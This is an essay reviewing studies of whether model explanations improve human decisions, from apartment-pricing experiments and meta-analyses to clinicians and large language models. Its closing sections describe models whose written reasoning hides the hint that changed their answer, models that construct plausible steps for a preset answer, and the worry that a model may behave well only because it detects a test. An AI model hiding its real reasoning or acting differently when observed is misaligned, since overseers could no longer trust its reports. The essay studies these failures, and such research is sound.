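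Both results can be true because the gap between a person's estimate and the model's is the same size whether the person guessed too high or too low relative to the model. Estimates of $1 million and $1.4 million are equally far from the model's $1.2 million, but $1.4 million is much further from the selling price of $649,000. The selling price is the better standard, since the point of correcting a model is to get closer to the truth.

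A second experiment, with 750 new participants, used prices one-tenth as high in case New York prices had confused people. The main results were the same. The model now predicted $150,000 for the three-bathroom apartment, and participants' estimates averaged about $141,000 when the coefficients were visible and $127,000 when they were hidden.

### Making a first guess

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all 12 apartments before they saw any model. They then went through the apartments again with the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards the advice as a share of how far they could have moved:

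weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1.1 million, they have moved $300,000 of a possible $400,000, which is a weight of 0.75. Someone who guessed $1.1 million at the start and kept that answer would end up equally close to the model without taking any advice.

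The average weight was 0.64 for the small visible model and 0.60 for the large hidden one, again not a significant difference. Participants who saw the same hidden model labeled "Human Expert" gave it an average weight of 0.61, so the label made no real difference either.

The full tables from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues show more mixed results. Across both sizes of model, people in this experiment moved further towards visible models than hidden ones, with weights of 0.64 and about 0.57. In the first experiment, their predictions differed from those of the visible models by about $160,000, compared with $148,000 for the hidden ones. Both differences are statistically significant, but they are small and point in opposite directions, so they give no reason to expect that showing people the coefficients will reliably make them follow a model more, or less, on ordinary cases.

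Surprisingly, seeing the model's coefficients no longer made people worse at correcting it. On both unusual apartments, people who saw them did about as well as people who didn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is information overload. People busy with the coefficients may not have noticed that the apartment was odd, whereas those who had already priced it themselves had looked at it properly. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who understood the small model had guessed high, because the model's price was high. Those who couldn't see the coefficients had guessed lower, apparently assuming that the model would allow for the strange layout. In the third experiment, the number on the screen was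 each person's own first estimate.

In most recent studies of reliance, people also give a first answer before seeing the advice. This may make them better at catching mistakes than they would be in an office where the model's answer appears first.

### Pointing out the unusual apartments

The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation on 800 people. Nobody had to guess the model's prediction, which removed that source of anchoring, and everyone had the two-input model. Half saw a warning in red when an apartment was unusual. It said that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was odd and asked them to take this into account. The researchers also added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The average estimates were:

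| | Three bathrooms in 726 sq ft | Three bathrooms in 350 sq ft |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Visible coefficients, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Hidden coefficients, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Visible coefficients, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Hidden coefficients, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

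Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than people who didn't. With the warning, both groups corrected it more, and the difference between them was no longer significant. People in this experiment didn't first make a guess about the model, so anchoring on such a guess can't explain the difference seen without the warning.

The result fits the overload explanation but doesn't prove it, since two coefficients and a subtraction are not much information to take in. People may instead have noticed the three bathrooms, seen a clear calculation that accounted for them, and concluded that the price was justified. A warning would have weakened that belief too. The researchers didn't record what people looked at or ask them to think aloud, so they can't tell the two explanations apart. The warning also came close to telling people that the model was wrong,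 which may be why it worked so well.

In practice, someone would have to decide which cases need a warning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual ones. They also suggest asking people for their own prediction first and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them. These are ideas for future research, since their experiments tested them only in part.

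### Understanding a model and judging it

The apartment experiments support part of Rudin and colleagues' case that interpretable models help people decide whether to trust them, since people were better at predicting the output of a small model whose coefficients they could see. But predicting that a model will estimate a price of $1.5 million is a different skill from noticing that $1.5 million is too much. Noticing the error requires knowledge of apartments and attention to the one on the screen. Seeing the coefficients provided neither, and may have distracted people from the apartment.

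For the same reason, a proxy that researchers have validated for one purpose may fail for another. If researchers had tested only forward simulation, they would have concluded that the small visible model was the best one to give people and missed the harm it did on the unusual apartments.

The researchers, however, did use the coefficients to find the model's fault. They saw that the formula would put an unreasonably high value on extra bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments to exploit this. They were checking the formula for problems in advance, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. Rudin's colleagues at the New York power company were also reviewing a finished model when they objected to the neutral cables. This suggests that visible workings are more useful to people who inspect a model before anyone relies on it than to people who judge its predictions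 one at a time. A hospital or court could have somebody read the model, list the cases it is likely to get wrong, and warn users when one comes up.

The experiments also did not test how people decide whether to use a model at all, because every participant in the main groups had to work with the one they were given. Rejecting it would have been a mistake, since it was much more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments. Knowing about the bathrooms was a reason to override the model occasionally, but the participants best placed to know about them overrode it least.

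### How far the results apply

The participants were lay people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They received a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, so bad estimates didn't reduce their pay. An experienced estate agent might have noticed the three bathrooms at once, with or without seeing the coefficients. But expertise in data doesn't seem to solve the problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists over-trusted and misused two interpretability tools, one for generalised additive models and the other for SHAP.

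These limits are common in the field. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 also relied on novices, mostly crowd workers, and about a third used a simulated AI system instead of a real one.

The study's models were a narrower sample than its participants. Both models were linear formulas, and the mistakes people failed to correct all came from a single fault in how the models priced bathrooms. A rule list might have made that fault easier or harder to notice. Participants could also see the number of bedrooms, which the two-input model ignored, so they may have given its predictions less weight for leaving out something that seemed important. The eight-input model had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, to allow for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and this may have looked like an error. Each session was also short, and people who used the same model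 for months might learn where it goes wrong.

Two studies from 2026 use similar tasks, but neither repeats the comparison between visible and hidden coefficients. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares three ways of explaining a black box that predicts house prices in the Netherlands. One explanation shows what would have to change for the model to predict a price 50,000 lower, which is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual task. The researchers deliberately used a decent but not outstanding model so that participants would not accept everything. Because the explanations are post hoc, the study can't show what people learn from reading a model itself.

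*Comparables XAI* (2026) provides some of the evidence that the apartment experiments lacked. Its participants thought aloud while they used explanations to estimate house prices, salaries or energy use. One objected that the model gave too much weight to education, because nobody cares about a degree "after 25 years of working". Another checked only that each adjustment went in a sensible direction and then followed the price the system gave. That check would not have caught the apartment model's fault, which was the amount it added for an extra bathroom, because an extra bathroom does usually raise the price.

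## When do explanations improve decisions, and not just trust?

Dozens of experiments have compared people who see explanations with people who don't, and their results conflict. Meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and give more weight to the more precise ones, have so far found a weak link between explanations and trust, and an even smaller effect on decisions.

### Ninety studies of trust

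Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, searched three databases for research published from 2017 to 2024. They found 1,305 studies and kept the 90 that reported the statistics they needed. The average correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.2, so explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak by the scale they cite.

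The results also varied more than chance would explain. About 78% of the variation between them came from real differences between the studies (I² = 78%), but Atf and Lewis did not test what those differences were. Comparing the 25 studies that used models interpretable by construction with the 30 that used methods such as SHAP and LIME would have been relevant to Rudin's case against post hoc explanation.

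A correlation doesn't show that explanations cause trust, either. People who already trust a system may find its explanations clearer.

### Decisions, with and without explanations

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles. Each experiment had a control group, gave each participant only one kind of help, and asked for decisions that could be scored as right or wrong. Haag required that participants see the explanations while deciding, and left out experiments in which people only predicted the model's output.

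Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier pooled nine articles under similar rules. They also required each experiment to report how well people did with no help at all. Both analyses measure effects in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the typical distance between one participant's score and the average. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals:

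| | 2022 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations, compared with advice alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Participants in that comparison | 999 | 7,706 |
| I² | 57% | 50% |
| Advice with explanations, compared with no help | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Participants in that comparison | 5,083 | 4,589 |
| I² | 85% | 86% |

In most of the experiments from 2022, a standard deviation was between 5 and 15 percentage points. If we take it as 10, people who get advice with explanations give about five more right answers in every 100 than with no help, and the explanations account for about one of those five.

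The two analyses share some experiments, so they are not independent. Schemmer and colleagues count a confidence score such as "80% sure" as a kind of explanation, while Haag counts advice with a score as ordinary advice. Despite this difference, they reached nearly the same figure, which is reassuring.

Haag found larger benefits in experiments with a higher risk of bias. In the 17 with a low risk, explanations improved performance by only 0.05, which could easily be chance. The improvement was 0.11 in experiments that raised some concerns, such as researchers not explaining how they assigned people to groups, and 0.28 in the four with a high risk. Without those four, the overall effect falls to 0.07, and its confidence interval includes zero.

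The type of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar past cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show what would change the prediction. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Haag concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the setting. But when Haag removed the five most unusual results, I² (the share of variation between results that isn't due to chance) fell from 50% to 15%, and the average effect barely changed. Removing outliers always makes the remaining results look more alike, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that explanations made little difference in most experiments.

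Haag couldn't test whether the model's accuracy or the faithfulness of its explanations mattered, because too few experiments reported them. Most of the explanations were post hoc, so the average is weak evidence about models that people can read directly.

### Why more trust may not help

A correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between two equally sized groups, one with explanations and one without, which is more than four times the effect on decisions. The conversion is rough because many of the trust studies did not compare two such groups, but it suggests that explanations affect people's reported trust in a model more than the quality of their decisions.

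Trusting a model more improves decisions only if the extra trust goes mainly to correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which people chose insulin doses for someone with diabetes. Participants who saw explanations followed the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, but their choices were not significantly better.

People may also prefer the less useful explanation. In a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants judged from photographs whether meals had a fat content above a threshold. They were right 46.5% of the time on their own, 68% with a model's advice, and 74% when the advice came with explanations. Some explanations gave examples of similar meals and others gave a rule. The examples were better at helping people spot the model's mistakes, but people preferred the rules and trusted them more, so a developer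 who chose between the two with a trust questionnaire would have picked the less useful kind.

People may trust an explanation even when it contains no useful information. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites research in which people trusted these placebo explanations about as much as real ones.

### The same explanations on two tasks

Alufaisan and colleagues tested one kind of explanation on two tasks, with about 50 people in each group. The explanation was a rule listing the facts that were enough to fix the model's prediction, whatever the other facts were. The average scores, which Schemmer and colleagues reproduce, went in opposite directions:

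| Task | No help | Advice alone | Advice with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a person's income bracket | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Predict whether a defendant will reoffend | 63.7% | 63.9% | 60% |

On the second task, the advice itself hardly helped, so explanations had little benefit to increase. Alufaisan and colleagues found no overall benefit from the rules and suggested information overload as a reason.

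Schemmer and colleagues report that advice with explanations helped a lot with text (0.72) but made almost no difference with data in tables (0.01). I think the choice of tasks explains this gap at least as well as the type of data does. Seven of the eight comparisons with tables asked people to predict what defendants would do, and the eighth was the income task, where help raised scores considerably. Both figures also compare explained advice with no help, so they may show only that the models' advice was more useful on the text tasks.

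Explanations can also change which mistakes people make without changing how many. Carton and colleagues asked people to identify abusive comments and highlighted the words that had influenced the model. Accuracy stayed at about 52%, but people missed more abusive comments and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones, perhaps because they judged the highlighted words and skimmed the rest.

### The cost of checking the advice

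Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people may reasonably decide that checking a model's advice isn't worth the effort. They ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

Explanations reduced overreliance in the hard mazes but not the easy ones. Following a suggested route through a hard maze is much less work than finding one, while people could check the answer to an easy maze almost as quickly without an explanation. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less, and people relied less on wrong advice when a right answer earned them more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations didn't make checking much easier.

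In an invented example, a worker earns 10 cents for each right answer and uses a model that is right 80% of the time. Checking catches every mistake, so it gains the worker an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 cents per case. If a check takes a minute and the worker values a minute at 5 cents, the worker should accept every answer unchecked. An explanation that shortens the check to 15 seconds lowers its cost to 1.25 cents, which makes checking worthwhile.

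But if the model improves to 95%, checking gains only 0.5 cents per case, and the worker should again stop checking. People will therefore tend to check good models less, even with good explanations. That may be sensible for a worker labelling pictures, but less so in a hospital, where a mistake the doctor doesn't take the time to catch harms the patient.

The maze explanations were also easy to check. Anyone can follow a route and see whether it reaches the exit, so it doesn't matter whether the route describes how the AI found its answer. Most explanations can't be checked this way. *Beyond Explainable AI* gives the example of a radiologist who has found a lesion on a mammogram and must decide whether to order a biopsy. A good saliency map highlights the lesion, which the radiologist has already seen, so it doesn't help with the decision.

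### Making people think first

Another way to reduce overreliance is to make people think before they accept the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this with 199 people who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal. One group had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Another had to wait for the suggestion, and a third saw it only if they asked. For comparison, other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

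All three groups received the same kind of advice, but prompts to think significantly reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The prompts were also most helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, although that group may have the least need for them.

The apartment-price experiments fit this result, since people who had priced the apartments themselves first were no longer worse at correcting a transparent model than an opaque one. But thinking first takes time on every case, including the large majority where the model is right. A hospital would probably want to save such prompts for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

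### Confidence scores or reasons?

Instead of giving reasons, a model can report how likely it is to be right. Bansal and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* They wanted to know whether a person and a model could do better together than either did alone, so they chose models about as accurate as the participants. People judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people saw each version of the advice. Schemmer and colleagues give these scores:

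| Task | No help | Advice with a confidence score | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82% | 89% | 87.5% to 89.5% |
| Book reviews | 87.5% | 90.5% | 91% to 92% |
| Law school questions | 58% | 69.5% | 68% to 70% |

People and models working together did better than either did alone, but explanations helped no more than a simple score did. These results cover several kinds of explanation, some produced by a computer and some by human experts. The explanations also made people more likely to accept the model's advice, whether or not it was right.

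A confidence score can help because it tells people where to look for mistakes. Suppose a model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. In 600 of them it reports 95% confidence and is right 570 times, and in the other 400 it reports 57.5% and is right 230 times. A person who is right 70% of the time without the model should accept its answers in the first group and decide the second group themselves, which gets 570 + 280 = 850 cases right without any explanation. But if the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for the person, who gets only 55% of them right, the total falls to 790, which is fewer than the 800 they would get right by accepting every answer.

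This may be why confidence scores often improve people's trust without improving their decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the model's real performance, while explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect. The scores alone still did not improve joint decisions, partly because people can correct the model only if they have knowledge it lacks.

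Confidence scores can also be wrong, and many neural networks are overconfident. A model is well calibrated if events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Nizri and colleagues tested whether improving calibration changes people's decisions. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people decided whether to approve loans. Each participant saw 20 cases and learned the real outcome after each one.

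Calibration reduced the average gap between the stated probability and the real frequency from about 9 percentage points to under 1 for rain, and from about 6 to under 1 for loans. It did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the model or how closely their decisions followed its predictions. This isn't very surprising, because people saw too few outcomes to notice the original error. If forecasts are right 80% of the time, the share of right forecasts in a set of 20 will typically differ from 80% by about 9 points by chance alone.

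Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the scores for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks, a stated probability p feels like

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ (gamma) set at 0.71, an estimate for Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%. The system therefore has to display about 90% to make people feel a 79% chance. People's decisions followed these adjusted scores more closely than the calibrated ones in both experiments, but people did not report more trust.

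Nizri and colleagues did not report whether people approved more of the loans that borrowers went on to repay, so following the scores more closely may not have improved their decisions. The adjustment also makes the displayed scores false. Someone who kept a record would find that "90%" meant 79%, and would have good reason to trust the system less.

One of their control groups gave a more encouraging result. It saw outcomes unrelated to the predictions, and it trusted the model least. This resembles the test of warranted trust that Jacovi and colleagues proposed. People noticed when the model was useless, although they couldn't detect smaller faults.

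Even a perfectly calibrated score only describes how often the model was right on past cases. It can't show people that new cases are different, which was the problem with the pneumonia model's predictions for patients with asthma. The reasons for a prediction may show this.

### Telling people about a model's limitations

A developer can also warn people about a model's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026). They showed 418 UK adults the output of an AI that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. For each of 15 photographs, participants saw a melanoma score, a reliability score that was low when the photograph was unlike the training data, and a saliency map.

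Beforehand, some participants saw no examples of the AI's output. Other groups saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A final group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though it showed the same skin.

Only this last warning made a reliable difference. It changed how people rated individual predictions, compared with people who had seen no examples, but only against some of the researchers' benchmarks. The warning made no difference to overall trust in the AI once the researchers accounted for factors such as people's general willingness to trust technology. It didn't matter whether the examples were good or bad, and people's ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

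Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than what they had learned beforehand. Each participant saw one of five sets of photographs, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the AI's real performance. The introduction they received beforehand added only about 3%.

This comparison probably exaggerates how much people learned from experience. If two people both give an average rating of 70%, but the AI was right on 80% of the first person's cases and 53% of the second's, their ratings are off by 10 and 17 points. The set of photographs then explains the difference in error, even though neither person reacted to the set they saw. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

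Participants also gave nearly the same answers when asked about their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, so they may not have seen these as different questions. The study shows that a concrete warning can change people's judgements. But participants didn't have to decide whether a patient should see a doctor, so we don't know whether the warning would help them make better decisions.

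### Clinicians

Most of these participants were lay people, and doctors might use explanations better because they know more about the subject. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies of practising clinicians. In five studies, explanations increased trust. In three, they had no significant effect, and in the other two they could raise or lower trust, depending on how clear the explanations were. Every study had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one involved only two physicians.

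In a study of cancer prescribing, some physicians and pharmacists skipped the explanations because they were too complicated, seemed redundant or slowed down the decision. Others looked at them only to confirm what they already thought.

One study in the review also measured accuracy. Gaube and colleagues asked 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine and 106 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays using advice shown with or without marks indicating what it was based on. The marks made the non-radiologists more accurate but did not significantly help the radiologists. Neither group became more confident in its diagnoses, so measuring only confidence would have missed the benefit.

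*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that plots a patient's risk over time, ranks the factors behind it and adds a written summary. Sixteen clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics each assessed five patients with the system and five without it. With the system, the clinicians reported significantly less mental effort and more confidence, but they were not significantly more accurate.

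Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight of the clinicians, all at one hospital. With five patients in each condition, the group made 40 assessments with the system and 40 without:

| Clinicians | Right with the system | Right without it |
|---|---|---|
| Five senior | 20 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Three junior | 9 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| All eight | 29 of 40 | 25 of 40 |

These numbers are far too small to show that the system helps senior staff and harms junior ones, but a larger study should look for that pattern. Screen recordings of 12 clinicians suggest a possible reason for it. The senior ones inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as the junior ones, and took slightly longer with the system than without it. The junior ones seem to have accepted more of its analysis as given. Because the control condition had no AI, the study can't separate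 the effect of the explanations from the effect of the predictions.

The clearest test of whether explanations protect doctors from a bad model is older. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the advice came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Without any advice, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The advice changed this by the following number of percentage points:

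| Model | Advice alone | Advice with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps may have reduced the harm from the biased model by about two points, but that difference could be chance. Even with the heat maps, clinicians did much worse than with no model. A sentence saying that the model had relied on the patient's age would have been much easier to object to than a highlighted patch on an X-ray.

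### Can explanations calibrate trust?

*Beyond Explainable AI* argues that explaining black boxes to their users is a fundamentally flawed way to calibrate trust, and that better explanation methods won't fix it. According to the paper, a faithful explanation of a complicated model will overwhelm most users, while one they can follow will leave out or distort what the model does. It proposes that experts instead test a model's outputs and certify the model for use. Doctors, for example, prescribed paracetamol safely for decades on the basis of clinical trials, although nobody fully understood how it worked.

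The pooled results support much of this criticism. Explanations improved decisions by only 0.09 standard deviations, and by less in the better experiments, which is not what we would expect if they reliably helped people tell good advice from bad. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, confidence scores helped calibrate trust, but explanations did not.

But some explanations have helped people find a model's mistakes, including examples of similar meals and routes through a difficult maze. The maze route was both simple and sufficient, because people could check it against the maze without knowing anything about the model. The paper's dilemma applies to explanations meant to describe a complicated model, and people don't always need such a description to judge its advice.

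The paper also cites the 9.1-point fall among the 457 clinicians as evidence of a problem with explanations. The explanations did fail to protect the clinicians from the biased model, but the model did at least as much harm without explanations, so the result is evidence against the model rather than against explaining it.

Certification would help a hospital decide whether to buy a model, and it would probably have caught the biased one, but it wouldn't tell a doctor whether the advice about a particular patient is wrong. A certified model that is right 95% of the time still gives wrong advice about one patient in 20. Doctors need a confidence score, a reason they can check or independent knowledge of the case to recognise the wrong advice.

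The paper explicitly excludes interpretable models from its criticism, and few of the experiments that Haag pooled used one. Neither source gives much evidence about whether doctors would catch more mistakes with a model like the sleep apnoea score, where they can check every point against the patient's record.

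## Do the same criteria work for large language models?

Nobody can check a chatbot's answer the way a doctor can check the sleep apnoea score. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models produce an answer one word or part of a word at a time, and each piece can take billions of multiplications.

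These models also aren't limited to one domain. Vallon and colleagues could ask five clinicians how each feature should affect a prediction about prostate cancer, but one chatbot answers questions about tenancy law, chest pain and computer code. Unlike a rule list, it can also write a fluent account of how it reached an answer, and that account may be false. Rudin and colleagues argue in their slides that plausible-looking explanations won't be enough without a guarantee that they are true.

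### What would satisfy each criterion

Domain-specific constraints still make sense for a particular use of a language model, but not for the model as a whole. For example, a hospital could require an assistant that answers questions about drug doses to quote the guideline behind each dose, so that a pharmacist could check it. The quote wouldn't show how the model reached its answer, though, since the model might have produced the dose first and found a passage afterwards. Sparsity doesn't help either. Rudin and colleagues group words with pixels as features that people can't interpret individually.

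Large language models cannot be simulatable in Lipton's strict sense, but a weaker version of the criterion requires only that a person can predict what the model will do. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". That would be a silly rule, but if the explanation were accurate, anyone could predict that the model would refuse to discuss a bath bomb and agree to discuss a grenade.

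In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave a range of 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts. The explanation that the names caused the error meets the weaker standard, because it predicts how other names will affect the answer. "Upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

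Decomposability would require the parts inside the network to mean something to people. Researchers try to find such parts with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that represent a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. They label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. In the code example, a feature labelled "numerical range" that became active at the word "max" would be a part a programmer could understand. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and finds that differences in design, aims and experimental settings make it hard to judge how well the method works.

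Descriptive accuracy requires an account to match what the model did. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats this reasoning as faithful if the question affects the answer only through the written steps. Suppose a model has memorised the answer to a famous puzzle and would give that answer no matter what the steps contained. The steps may all be correct, but they don't describe how the model got the answer.

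Relevance is the easiest criterion to extend to large language models because it depends on who is asking, not on the model's size. A programmer wants to know which names confuse Gemma, and a tenant wants to know which law an answer relies on, but neither would learn much from a list of active features.

### How three methods score

Sanchez and Yu applied their five tiers of evidence to three methods that involve language models, all of which Yu helped develop:

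| Tier | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accurate, faithful and relevant | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 2. Experts can check the results | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 3. Results are stable and mean the same to everyone | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial |
| 4. Works on dozens of tasks | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 5. New experiments confirm the results | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Robust |

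Sanchez and Yu describe applying CD-T to a language model that reads pathology reports and assigns a Gleason score, which grades prostate cancer. The method finds a group of attention heads, the components that control how much each word influences the others, and lists the words these heads weight most heavily. Urologists confirmed that the words were medically relevant, and the lists helped them tell better models from worse ones. But Sanchez and Yu see no clear evidence that doctors can consistently translate a group of attention heads into a clinical reason.

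SPEX hides different combinations of words from a model to find which words matter jointly. It was tested on questions that require facts from several documents, to see whether the model had combined them. Even researchers find the combinations hard to interpret. The human annotations available for comparison were plain lists of words, so they can't confirm that a particular combination mattered.

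GCT, the method for studying brain regions, uses a language model but doesn't explain a chatbot's answers. The two methods that explain a language model's own output have nothing at the fifth tier.

### The reasoning a model writes

A common test of written reasoning adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model then switches to B, faithful reasoning ought to mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young then tested 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the rate of faithful reasoning ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

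These rates depend heavily on the scoring method. Young had a language model judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint, which gave an average of 69.7%. The average was 82.6% when a program searched for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to other language models. For the professor hint, the judge's figure was 53.9% and the program's was 97.3%. Reasoning can mention the professor and then argue for B on other grounds, so finding the phrase doesn't settle whether the account is faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its earlier figure, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit.

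Which text people see also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. People would have found the hint in about a third of the cases by reading only the answers, and in nearly nine in ten by reading the reasoning. But Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the reasoning. A summary could easily omit the hint.

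Even the full text is hard to interpret. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step mattered by having the model finish its answer 50 times from each point in the reasoning. The importance of a step is

P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing from before it).

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two steps that look equally important in the text. When it wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, the probability did not change. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

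In a small model, only about 2% of steps shifted the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out these steps from the text, and the best model not trained for the task scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. The other 98% of steps aren't necessarily padding, because a step can be essential to an argument and still score zero if the model would have written something equivalent without it. But when the researchers added a hint to questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, the share of responses with at least one important step fell from 58% to 15%, apparently because the hint had settled most answers before the reasoning began.

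Faithful reasoning can also be wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between the faithfulness of a model's reasoning and the correctness of its answer, although less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain (correlations of 0.33 to 0.80). If users could tell that the reasoning was faithful, they would know what to check, but they would still have to check whether it was correct.

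### Looking inside the network

Internal analysis can reveal things that a model's written reasoning leaves out. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic traced the influence of features on one another inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the map of these influences showed that the model had started from a given answer and produced plausible steps to support it, although its written reasoning didn't reveal this.

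Such cases don't show how often internal analysis helps. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on thousands of odd behaviours like the randomNum error, most of them from real conversations. They edited the prompts and recorded which edits changed the behaviour. Then they asked another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict the effect of each edit, either from the conversation alone or with the help of one of three tools that read the original model's internal activity: a sparse autoencoder, a tool that described the activity in plain language, and a tool that answered questions about it.

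None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for both models studied, and when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The plain-language descriptions stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The same kinds of tool have helped researchers uncover secrets that other researchers deliberately trained into a model. Those secrets stand out because they appear nowhere in the conversation, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake, such as the word "max", is already in the text. Karvonen and colleagues also tested only tools that read a model's activity. A map of influences, like Anthropic's, might show causes better.

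They concede that nobody needs a tool to predict the effect of an edit they could try themselves. Internal analysis would be most valuable where no such experiment is possible, for example to find out whether a model behaved well only because it had detected a test. However, they regard its failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for these harder ones.

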